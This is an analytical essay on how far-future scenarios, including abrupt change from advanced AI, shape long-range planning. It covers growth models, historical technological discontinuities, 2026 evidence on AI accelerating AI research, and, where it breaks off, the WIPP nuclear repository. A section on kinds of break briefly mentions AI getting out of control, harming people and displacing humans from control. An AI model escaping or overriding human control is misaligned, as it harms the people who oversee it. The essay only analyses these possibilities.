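# How far-future scenarios with discontinuous technological change shape long-term planning

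## What is a far-future scenario, and what makes one stable or discontinuous?

A far-future scenario describes one way civilisation could develop over a century or more. Governments, companies and researchers write such scenarios because some of today's decisions bind people that far ahead, yet nobody can predict precisely what the world will be like then. Many scenarios assume a world that stays recognisably human and changes at roughly the current pace. Others centre on an abrupt break, which might come from a catastrophe or a technology such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

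Suppose a city must choose a site for a new port, with breakwaters and quays that should last a hundred years. The cheaper site is on low ground beside the old docks, with no room to expand. The more expensive one is thirty kilometres up the coast. To compare them, engineers need an assumption about how much cargo will arrive in the 2120s. If traffic grows by 2% a year, it will increase a little more than sevenfold over the century, and the cheaper site will be far too small. If traffic levels off along with population, that site may be enough. If automated factories let every region make most of its own goods, neither port will handle much cargo. The council will probably argue about cost and noise, but the choice depends on an assumption about the twenty-second century that appears in an appendix as a growth rate.

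In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that debates on climate change, nuclear waste, biodiversity and research funding often rest on unstated assumptions about humanity's future. Some scholars of technology policy argue that planners can do without prediction if they have knowledge, attention to the present, an ability to learn, and institutions that adapt. Bostrom answers that each of these depends on prediction. Learning from experience, for instance, helps only if old lessons will apply to new situations. This is a good answer, but it shows only that planners need some beliefs about the future, not how detailed those beliefs can be. Predictability is a matter of degree, and it does not always fall as planners look further ahead. It may be hard to guess where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but easy to guess where she will be after five hours, when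 she has reached her destination.

### Scenarios, forecasts and projections

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Ideally it includes a probability and a date so that someone can score it later, such as a 70% chance that the port will handle twice its present traffic by 2060. A projection describes only what follows if stated assumptions hold, as when the consultants extended the 2% rate over a century. The IPCC (2024), the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, similarly distinguishes projections from predictions in its glossary because projections depend on assumptions that "may or may not be realised".

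A scenario is an internally consistent description of one way the future could go, not necessarily the most likely one. Under the IPCC's definition, it should also be plausible and rest on coherent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. A scenario often includes projections. The writer fixes a story about politics and technology, and a model then computes population or emissions from the story's assumptions. *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*, a poster by the IPCC's mitigation group, notes that one assessment report covered 900 mitigation scenarios. Because these futures are incompatible with each other, they make sense as a range of possibilities rather than as forecasts.

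Writers use the word "scenario" more loosely than the glossaries suggest, especially when it comes to probability. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a critique of global scenario studies, argues that a rich analysis considers several very different futures without assigning them mathematical probabilities. Hughes, reviewing how researchers classify scenarios, describes schemes that separate "probable" scenarios from merely "possible" ones. So the word alone does not tell a reader how likely the author thinks the described future is.

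RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty, in almost the same words as the climate panel, as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. The port could involve all three. Economists may disagree about whether automation shrinks trade, oceanographers about the odds of a fast rise in sea level, and residents about how much weight people living in 2120 deserve.

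### Two maps of the long run

Two attempts to classify very long futures recur in the literature. In the larger one, *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ask what civilisation will look like in a million, a billion or a trillion years. They define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the entire time it could continue to exist, and they propose four classes of trajectory.

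On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly similar to how it is now. Demographers and economists mostly study this kind of trajectory, by extrapolating trends. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do civilisation significant harm. Humans may go extinct, or survivors may keep farming but lose industry, or lose both and perhaps rebuild. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. The possible breakthroughs the paper lists are AI, biotechnology that remakes human bodies and minds, and manufacturing with atomic precision. On an astronomical trajectory, civilisation establishes a lasting presence beyond Earth. Small bases that depend on supplies from Earth would not qualify, because they would not outlast civilisation there.

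Baum and colleagues accept that the classes overlap. A breakthrough in AI could cause a catastrophe or make space settlement possible, and a single scenario may pass through several classes in turn.

Bostrom instead pictures technological development over time as a line on a graph, and sorts futures by whether the line stays within a band representing "the human condition". In extinction, the line ends. In recurrent collapse, it rises and falls within the band indefinitely, which would require a peculiar cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation that arises but never strong enough to kill off the species. In a plateau, the line levels off, either near today's level or after climbing further. In posthumanity, it rises above the band. Any one of these changes would count as posthuman: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of the population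 far cleverer than anyone now alive, near-complete control over what most people see and feel, the near-disappearance of psychological suffering, or something equally profound.

| Class in Baum and colleagues | Nearest family in Bostrom | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Plateau | A plateau may lie well above today's level, and it rules out endless growth |
| Catastrophe | Extinction; recurrent collapse | One collapse followed by full recovery is a catastrophe trajectory but not a recurrent one |
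| Technological transformation | Posthumanity | Posthumanity can arrive by slow, steady growth, without a sudden breakthrough |
| Astronomical | No separate family; mostly posthumanity | A few small, self-sufficient colonies could leave the human condition intact |

The maps also differ in how they define "human". Baum and colleagues count as human any civilisation that traces back to the present population, including one led by machines that people or their descendants built. A world in which robots have replaced everybody could therefore count as a technological transformation, and even a flourishing one. Bostrom treats the end of *Homo sapiens* as extinction in one sense even when a successor species carries on, but he classifies the successor's future as posthumanity. Planners using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether humanity survives in the same machine-run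 future.

### What "stable" can mean

In ordinary speech, a stable future is one in which things continue, which could mean that the state of civilisation stays the same, that the trends changing that state continue, or that those trends keep changing in the same way. Baum and colleagues note this ambiguity and describe the three possibilities mathematically, using the level of some measure of civilisation, its first derivative with respect to time, and its second derivative.

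A scenario can follow a stable trend and still end in a radically different world. At the consultants' 2% growth rate, a quantity doubles every 35 years. If the quantity is the output of the world economy, it is 7 times larger after a century, 52 times after two, about 20,000 times after five, and some 400 million times after a thousand years. The growth rate never changes, yet the world at the end has almost nothing in common with the world at the start, if such an end is physically possible at all.

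Whether growth looks like a steady trend depends on how output is plotted. If an economy grows at a constant 2% a year, the yearly increase in dollars gets bigger as the economy does, so the first derivative of output keeps rising. Economists usually plot the logarithm of output, ln Y(t) = ln Y(0) + t × ln 1.02, which is a straight line with a second derivative of zero, even over a thousand years.

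Conversely, the state of the world can stay fixed only if its trends break. Bostrom, writing in about 2007, calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. For the world to stay at its 2007 level, growth that had lasted for generations would have to stop. Assuming a familiar world in 2100 and assuming steady growth until then may both seem cautious, but they are very different assumptions.

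A third kind of continuity is in how trends themselves change. World population has been growing at a steadily falling rate, and demographers extrapolate that slowdown. Economic growth has instead sped up over the long run, and the time the world economy takes to double has dropped sharply on several occasions, including the coming of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. Anyone who extrapolates that pattern should expect another drop at some point, and Bostrom remarks that one in this century could leave the economy several orders of magnitude larger by the century's end. Such an explosion of growth would fit the pattern of economic history as a whole, even though it would break with the trend over any shorter period. The evidence for the pattern is thin because it consists of only a handful of transitions.

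Baum and colleagues define a status quo trajectory as one with no radical change in either the state of civilisation or its underlying trends, and whose important attributes keep a form that people today would broadly recognise. This definition covers the full range of the United Nations' 2017 population projections, whose 95% interval for 2100 ran from about 9.5 to 13.5 billion people. Under it, the 2% path starts as status quo and at some point stops being so, but no event marks the date. Baum and colleagues concede that which attributes matter is partly an ethical question, and they call it a matter of interpretation whether today's civilisation continues that of 1,000, 100 or even 20 years ago. The boundary is therefore a judgement, which is a weakness in the scheme, but a sharper line would have to be arbitrary.

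Some of the best-known predictions of upheaval assume that an existing trend will continue, so the disagreement over them is about which trend to extend. Baum and colleagues cite forecasts of catastrophe that extend trends in environmental damage, and forecasts of transformative AI that extend Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the performance of computer hardware. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

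### Three kinds of break

A discontinuity is a change in the state or growth of civilisation that is too large and fast to predict from earlier trends. Writers use the word for at least three different events, and arguments about whether a discontinuity is coming are often confused because people mean different ones.

The mildest discontinuity is a jump above trend. Suppose that in year 50 of the 2% path, output doubles within a few years and then goes back to growing at 2%. From then on, the economy is twice as large as it would have been and stays 35 years ahead of its old path.

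A lasting rise in the growth rate has a smaller effect at first than the one-off doubling, but a much larger one later. If growth moves from 2% to 4% in year 50 and stays there, output in year 100 is about 2.6 times what it would have been on the old path, which is close to the result of the one-off doubling. By year 200 it is 18 times, and the gap is still widening. The Industrial Revolution was a change of this kind. The two events can be hard to tell apart in the data from the early decades, but they call for different plans. After a one-off doubling, the port needs its first extension 35 years early, whereas under lasting faster growth it outgrows any fixed design.

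The third event is a loss of human control or human form. Baum and colleagues discuss AI that gets out of control and harms people, autonomous technologies that take charge, and the copying of human minds into computers. Such events need not change the rate of economic growth. Machines could take control while output kept growing at 2% a year, and growth accelerated during the Industrial Revolution while people stayed in charge and stayed human. Evidence for or against faster growth from AI is therefore not enough to show whether AI will displace people from control.

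*Global Discontinuity* defines discontinuity more narrowly, as a significant shift in the structure and dynamics of societies and their environment. It excludes disturbances after which the system returns to its earlier course, which would often rule out a recession or a pandemic. The one-off doubling is a borderline case, since the old growth rate comes back but the old level does not. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* does not require the change to be fast. It uses "hidden discontinuity" for developments that come from gradual, long-term processes or from several unspectacular trends in combination. Five centuries of 2% growth would fit that description well.

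### Where scenario work came from

The method began in military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. He had no record of such wars to extrapolate from, so he used disciplined stories in place of data. Kahn later turned to society as a whole, and in *The Year 2000* (1967) he and Anthony Wiener set out a "surprise-free" projection with variations around it, an early version of the status quo baseline.

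Businesses then began using scenarios. Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios* gives Royal Dutch Shell as the first documented case and names Pierre Wack among those who led the work. Wack's scenarios of the early 1970s made Shell's managers think through an oil shock before the one that came in 1973. In 1972 the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model called World3 to link population, production, resource use and environmental damage through feedback loops. Interest in such studies then declined for a time, which Goeminne and Mutombo attribute partly to World3's prediction having proved wrong. That verdict is disputable because it treats the model's runs as forecasts. The book presented them as conditional on their assumptions, and its standard run placed the collapse in the twenty-first century.

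Scenario development was about fifty years old by 2003. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) write in *An updated scenario typology* that the field was so varied that its practitioners lacked a shared vocabulary. Some of this work included abrupt change. In the 1990s, the Global Scenario Group described three types of future: "Conventional Worlds", which keep today's structures; "Barbarization", in which societies and environments degrade; and "Great Transitions", in which a better form of civilisation emerges.

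Writing on the technological singularity developed largely apart from this work, among mathematicians and computer scientists. Bostrom traces it to a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958, in which he and John von Neumann discussed how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted the change within thirty years, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later settled on about 2045. These are dated forecasts, whereas Kahn and Wack offered scenarios. They also combine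 two claims that Bostrom separates, that the change will be abrupt and that it will come within a few decades. Civilisation could reach the same posthuman condition gradually over centuries, or abruptly but much later.

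## Will civilisation stay much as it is, or will advanced AI change it abruptly?

Economic growth cannot continue at today's rate for ever. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, points out that 8,200 years of 2% annual growth would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, while the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Nobody could have left the galaxy by then, even at the speed of light. After 10,000 years, the economy would have grown by a factor of 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support some 10^16 economies as large as today's.

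There is a ceiling on how much value people can get from a finite amount of matter in a finite space, though nobody knows how high it is. The matter has only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements, and one of those must be the best. Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* reports that some readers saw no obstacle to continued growth, because output measures value and creative people could go on getting more value from the same materials. They have a point, since counting atoms does not tell anyone how valuable an arrangement of atoms can be.

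Measuring growth by energy use avoids the question of how to measure value. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, energy use that grew by about 2% a year would match the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way within 2,500 years. Because used energy ends up as heat, the same growth on Earth would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

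All this shows that present growth must end, but very little about how or when. The limits are centuries or millennia away, so they don't constrain a port that has to last until the 2120s. They also don't imply an abrupt change. If growth starts at 2% a year and the rate halves every hundred years, output levels off at about 17 times today's without a crash or leap. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* argues from similar physical limits that growth will fade towards zero.

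### Would a familiar world last?

Baum and colleagues doubt that a status quo trajectory can persist into the distant future, but their reasons apply on very different timescales. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion years. Major extinction events have been frequent enough that today's civilisation would be unlikely to last even one billion years. Neither fact matters to anyone planning for 2126, because the Sun's effect is too distant and five great extinctions in roughly 540 million years imply about a one-in-a-million chance per century.

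Baum and colleagues' other reasons do apply to the next few centuries. Technology and society are changing fast, and agriculture and industry have already transformed civilisation. They also consider the opposite case, that past upheavals may be a poor guide to the future, civilisation may have become good at absorbing shocks, and radical technologies may remain out of reach. They reply that people tend to overestimate how long their status quo will last. That may be true, but people living through rapid change could just as easily overestimate how long it will continue.

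Economists have a more specific argument for a long plateau. In rich countries, lasting growth in income per person depends mostly on new ideas, and new ideas need researchers. In a simple model, technology grows at the rate c × R / A^β, where A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. If β is above zero, growth slows as technology improves when the number of researchers is fixed, so the research workforce has to keep expanding to hold growth steady.

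So far it has expanded. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years, so research effort had to double in that time to hold growth constant. No country can keep doubling its research effort indefinitely with a stable population, let alone a falling one. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones considered a permanently shrinking population. In the model above, R then shrinks, the sum of all future research effort is finite, and technology approaches a ceiling. Living standards stop rising while the population falls towards zero.

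Population decline is a better argument for a plateau than physical limits, because it could take effect within a century or two. Birth rates in most countries are already too low to keep their populations from eventually shrinking. But the argument holds only if research still needs people.

### Growth has sped up before

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of steady growth rates, each much faster than the one before. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under modern industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next took over. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought the pattern weakly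 suggested that a new mode could appear within the next century.

The pattern is only weak evidence, because it contains just two transitions and the figures for ancient output are little better than guesses. But when a slow exponential and a fast one are added together, the fast one is invisible while it is small. An economist in 1700 who extrapolated the growth of farming societies would have missed industrial growth entirely, however good the data.

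An alternative to separate modes is one continuous feedback. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. A simple equation for this is dY/dt = aY^(1+b), where Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. The growth rate is then aY^b. If b is zero, growth is the familiar steady exponential. If b is positive, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and the solution is

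Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 − b × g × t)^(−1/b),

where g is the growth rate at the start. The term in brackets reaches zero after 1/(b × g) years, and output becomes infinite. With growth of 3% and b = 0.5, that takes about 67 years.

| Years from now | Output compared with today | Yearly growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 33 | 4 | 6% |
| 50 | 16 | 12% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |

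For the first three decades, this economy would grow only a little faster than usual. Almost all of its growth would come in the last ten years. The date is also very sensitive to b, which nobody can measure well. Setting b to 0.1 moves the date from 67 years away to 333.

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must stop describing the economy by that date at the latest. Some constraint that it leaves out, such as energy or the time it takes to build a factory, must limit growth first. In the best-known example, from 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen because families began to have fewer children as they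 grew richer, which broke the feedback loop in which more output led to more people.

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, uses a chart of two thousand years of world output to argue that growth has been faster than exponential. A reader replied in the comments that on a logarithmic scale the curve looks like several straight pieces, and that since 1950 it has been a single straight line. Both descriptions are fair, because the feedback that made growth accelerate over the long run has since stopped. The dispute is over whether anything could restart it.

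### How AI could restore the feedback, and what could block it

According to the Second Thoughts essay, people have always been able to build more factories but not more workers. AI could change that, because a computer program that does a person's work can be copied without anyone raising children.

In a standard model where owners of capital receive 40% of income, doubling the machines and buildings while the workforce stays the same raises output by about a third. If machines also do the work, doubling the machines doubles output, and some of that output can be used to build more machines. By itself this gives steady exponential growth, though perhaps at a much higher rate, which depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve as well. That happens if AI also does the research, since a larger economy can then run more artificial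 researchers, whose work makes the economy more productive. In the equation, b rises above zero again as long as the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The same essay imagines somebody landing ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055. The robots double their number every year, reaching ten million by 2065. Better materials and fusion power then halve the doubling time, and by 2075 there are ten trillion. Because nobody lives on Ceres, the robots meet no planning objections and take nobody's job. The essay uses the example to argue that regulation and other obstacles will hold AI back only "for a while". The example illustrates how a self-sufficient machine economy could avoid human obstacles, but its doubling times are assumptions. It doesn't establish whether robots could copy themselves within a year, including every chip and bearing, which is the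 main uncertainty.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt that the loop will close. If AI speeds up a share s of some work by a factor k, and people must still do the rest at the old speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). If AI does half the work instantly, the job goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The overall speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, which in most of the economy include clinical trials, construction and persuading other people to change how they work.

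Research on AI itself may escape some of this. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this means individual researchers are more than twice as productive. A commenter considered the opposite extreme, in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work used to take half of a researcher's time, sensible researchers would never produce more than double the code, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. The commenter leaned towards the second explanation, because teams could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

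### How often have technologies jumped?

Some writers expect AI to leap ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to find out how often other technologies have done so. Its researchers looked for inventions that seemed abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, chose a way to measure each, and gathered historical data. They then converted every jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine took it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

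The researchers called a discontinuity substantial if it represented more than ten years of progress, large if it represented at least a hundred, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point an obvious departure. Across 38 trends they found 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced them. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

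The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of trend. Nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. Other famous breakthroughs stayed close to trend. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the program that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not produce one in the accuracy of image recognition either, though that comparison rests on only two years of earlier competition data.

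Results also depend on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of the largest ships, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend of the sort in the last table.

The study gives a base rate of about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or roughly a 10% chance over a century. The true figure for a typical technology is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked cases that already looked discontinuous, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists 50 technologies, of which 12 seemed to have had a big discontinuity. It guesses that a third of those would hold up under closer study, which leaves 4 in 50, and suspects that even this is too high. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*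 (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) takes the default chance of a particular discontinuity to be quite low. It finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

This is useful evidence against one scenario, in which a single insight turns a mediocre AI into an overwhelming one overnight, but much weaker evidence that the world will stay much as it is. Chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018, yet in that time they went from losing to strong human players to beating all of them. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that can produce 50% economic growth to arrive before AI that can produce 100%, probably by years. That progress would be continuous in AI Impacts' sense and would still transform the world within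 a decade.

A jump in one measure can also leave society largely unchanged. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosives more cost-effective, and the telegraph did not put world output centuries ahead. Lasting changes in the speed of progress may matter more for planners. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors, which carry current without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

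### Normal technology or intelligence explosion

Two positions dominate the argument about what AI will do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant.

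Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that benchmark scores don't distinguish. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations then change how they work to use them well. Each step has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity at first, because owners just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after engineers had redesigned the factory floor around many small motors and managers had reorganised the work. Adoption is slower still in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous, and rightly so. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that much of the knowledge AI lacks has never been written down. Somebody has to acquire it by trying things in the world and waiting for the results, as the makers of self-driving cars discovered.

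People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept most of this but consider it irrelevant, because the feedback loop can run inside a few AI companies without passing through hospitals or factories. These companies can use the AI they build immediately, and they need no regulator's approval to let it write the next training program. Experiments on AI take place on computers, and copying a good artificial researcher takes little beyond the computing power to run it. So research could speed up enormously while the rest of the economy has hardly begun to adapt. By the time slow institutions became an obstacle, AI systems would be far more capable than the ones those institutions had failed to adopt, and might be able to do without the institutions, as the robots on Ceres do.

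Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, compared published forecasts and found that low estimates have AI adding a few per cent to world output over a decade, while high ones predict explosive growth. The low estimates are based on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, and the high ones on AI that can match people and improve itself, so an economist could accept both calculations.

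But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some disagreement remains even when people share definitions and data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to hit bottlenecks, as any other human activity does, while the other side expects AI to clear them faster than they appear. This is the disagreement that recent evidence might settle.

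### The evidence from late 2026

AI has certainly become more capable, and quickly. In data for 2019 to 2025, O'Neill and colleagues found that the difficulty of the tasks that models could complete four times out of five doubled about every seven months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led it, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

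AI has also begun to solve open problems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These results rule out reading "normal technology" to mean that AI would only ever recombine what people already knew, but they don't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim that the world absorbs inventions slowly.

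Whether AI is speeding up its own development is harder to see from outside. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration beginning around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This new method explains the acceleration without AI speeding up its own development. Revenue is ambiguous too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) shows that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even though neither company's growth sped up. Total growth in Hanson's model speeds up in the same way, as a faster growth mode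 becomes a larger part of the economy.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far. METR evaluates AI systems and is independent of AI companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

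The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Such an index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, but nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much real ability as one lower down.

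METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration in research. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

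The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks unreleased models rule out a single step up followed by progress at the old rate, though one could still argue for that from public models alone.

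*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up in labour is roughly tenfold today.

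Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. I would not lean on the agreement.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial with early-2025 tools, Becker, Rush and colleagues found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools are now far better, but people's own reports of how much they help are no more reliable.

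There are further limits on what one can conclude from benchmarks. Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

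The wider economy has changed little so far. American productivity, or output per hour of work, is growing by about 2% a year, close to its average since the Second World War.

### What would tell the two views apart

Narayanan and Kapoor would predict rapid progress in the laboratory and ordinary productivity growth outside it, because they think adoption lags behind invention. People who expect an intelligence explosion would predict the same for the period before AI takes over most research. Even a substantial effect on productivity would be hard to detect at this stage. If AI halved the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by about 2.5% in total. Spread over three years, that is about 0.8 percentage points a year, which normal variation in productivity growth could easily hide.

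A doubling in the speed of AI research does not settle the question either, because a very good tool could cause a single doubling. The outcome depends on whether the speed-up compounds. Suppose each further doubling requires as much progress as the old pace produced in two years. At twice the old pace, the first takes one year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the pace becomes infinite after two years, as in the hyperbolic equation. If each doubling instead needs four times as much progress as the last, because ideas are getting harder to find, the first still takes a year, but the second takes two and the third takes four. Both paths begin with the same doubling, and METR's data cover only about a year of faster progress.

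The best evidence would therefore be the pace of AI research over the next year or two, adjusted for growth in computing power and measured on work that is hard to check as well as on benchmarks. If the pace keeps rising, and each doubling comes sooner than the last, bottlenecks are not limiting it and the normal-technology view becomes much harder to defend. If the pace settles at two or three times the old rate, or falls back, AI research is following the pattern of other industries that acquired a powerful tool.

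Sarma and colleagues instead suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. That would be a good reason to look again, but it would not show which of the two views is right, because under the bottleneck formula, automating half of the work can at most double the speed if people still have to do the other half. Productivity figures, which national statisticians publish, would be more conclusive. Several years of American productivity growth at 5% or more would be hard to reconcile with adoption over decades. On the intelligence-explosion view, however, that evidence would arrive after the most important changes had happened inside the laboratories, where the relevant measurements are mostly confidential.

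## Why do official long-range plans assume a world like today's?

Government agencies that plan for decades or centuries ahead rarely take a side on how much AI will change the world. Most calculate as if society will stay much as it is, sometimes against the advice of their own experts. The clearest example is a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, where the US government asked sixteen people to imagine the site's next 10,000 years and then adopted a rule that excluded most of what they imagined from the safety calculations.

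The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a set of rooms cut into a bed of salt, 655 metres below the desert and about 40 kilometres east of Carlsbad. It holds rags, tools, sludges and other material that the nuclear weapons programme contaminated, mostly with plutonium. Federal regulations required a reasonable expectation that releases would stay within set limits for 10,000 years. Earlier calculations had found that nothing would escape for 50,000 years if nobody disturbed the site, so the main danger was that somebody would drill or dig into the waste without knowing it was there. The safety case therefore depended on whether people thousands of years from now would want oil and whether they could read a warning.

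### A panel on the next 10,000 years

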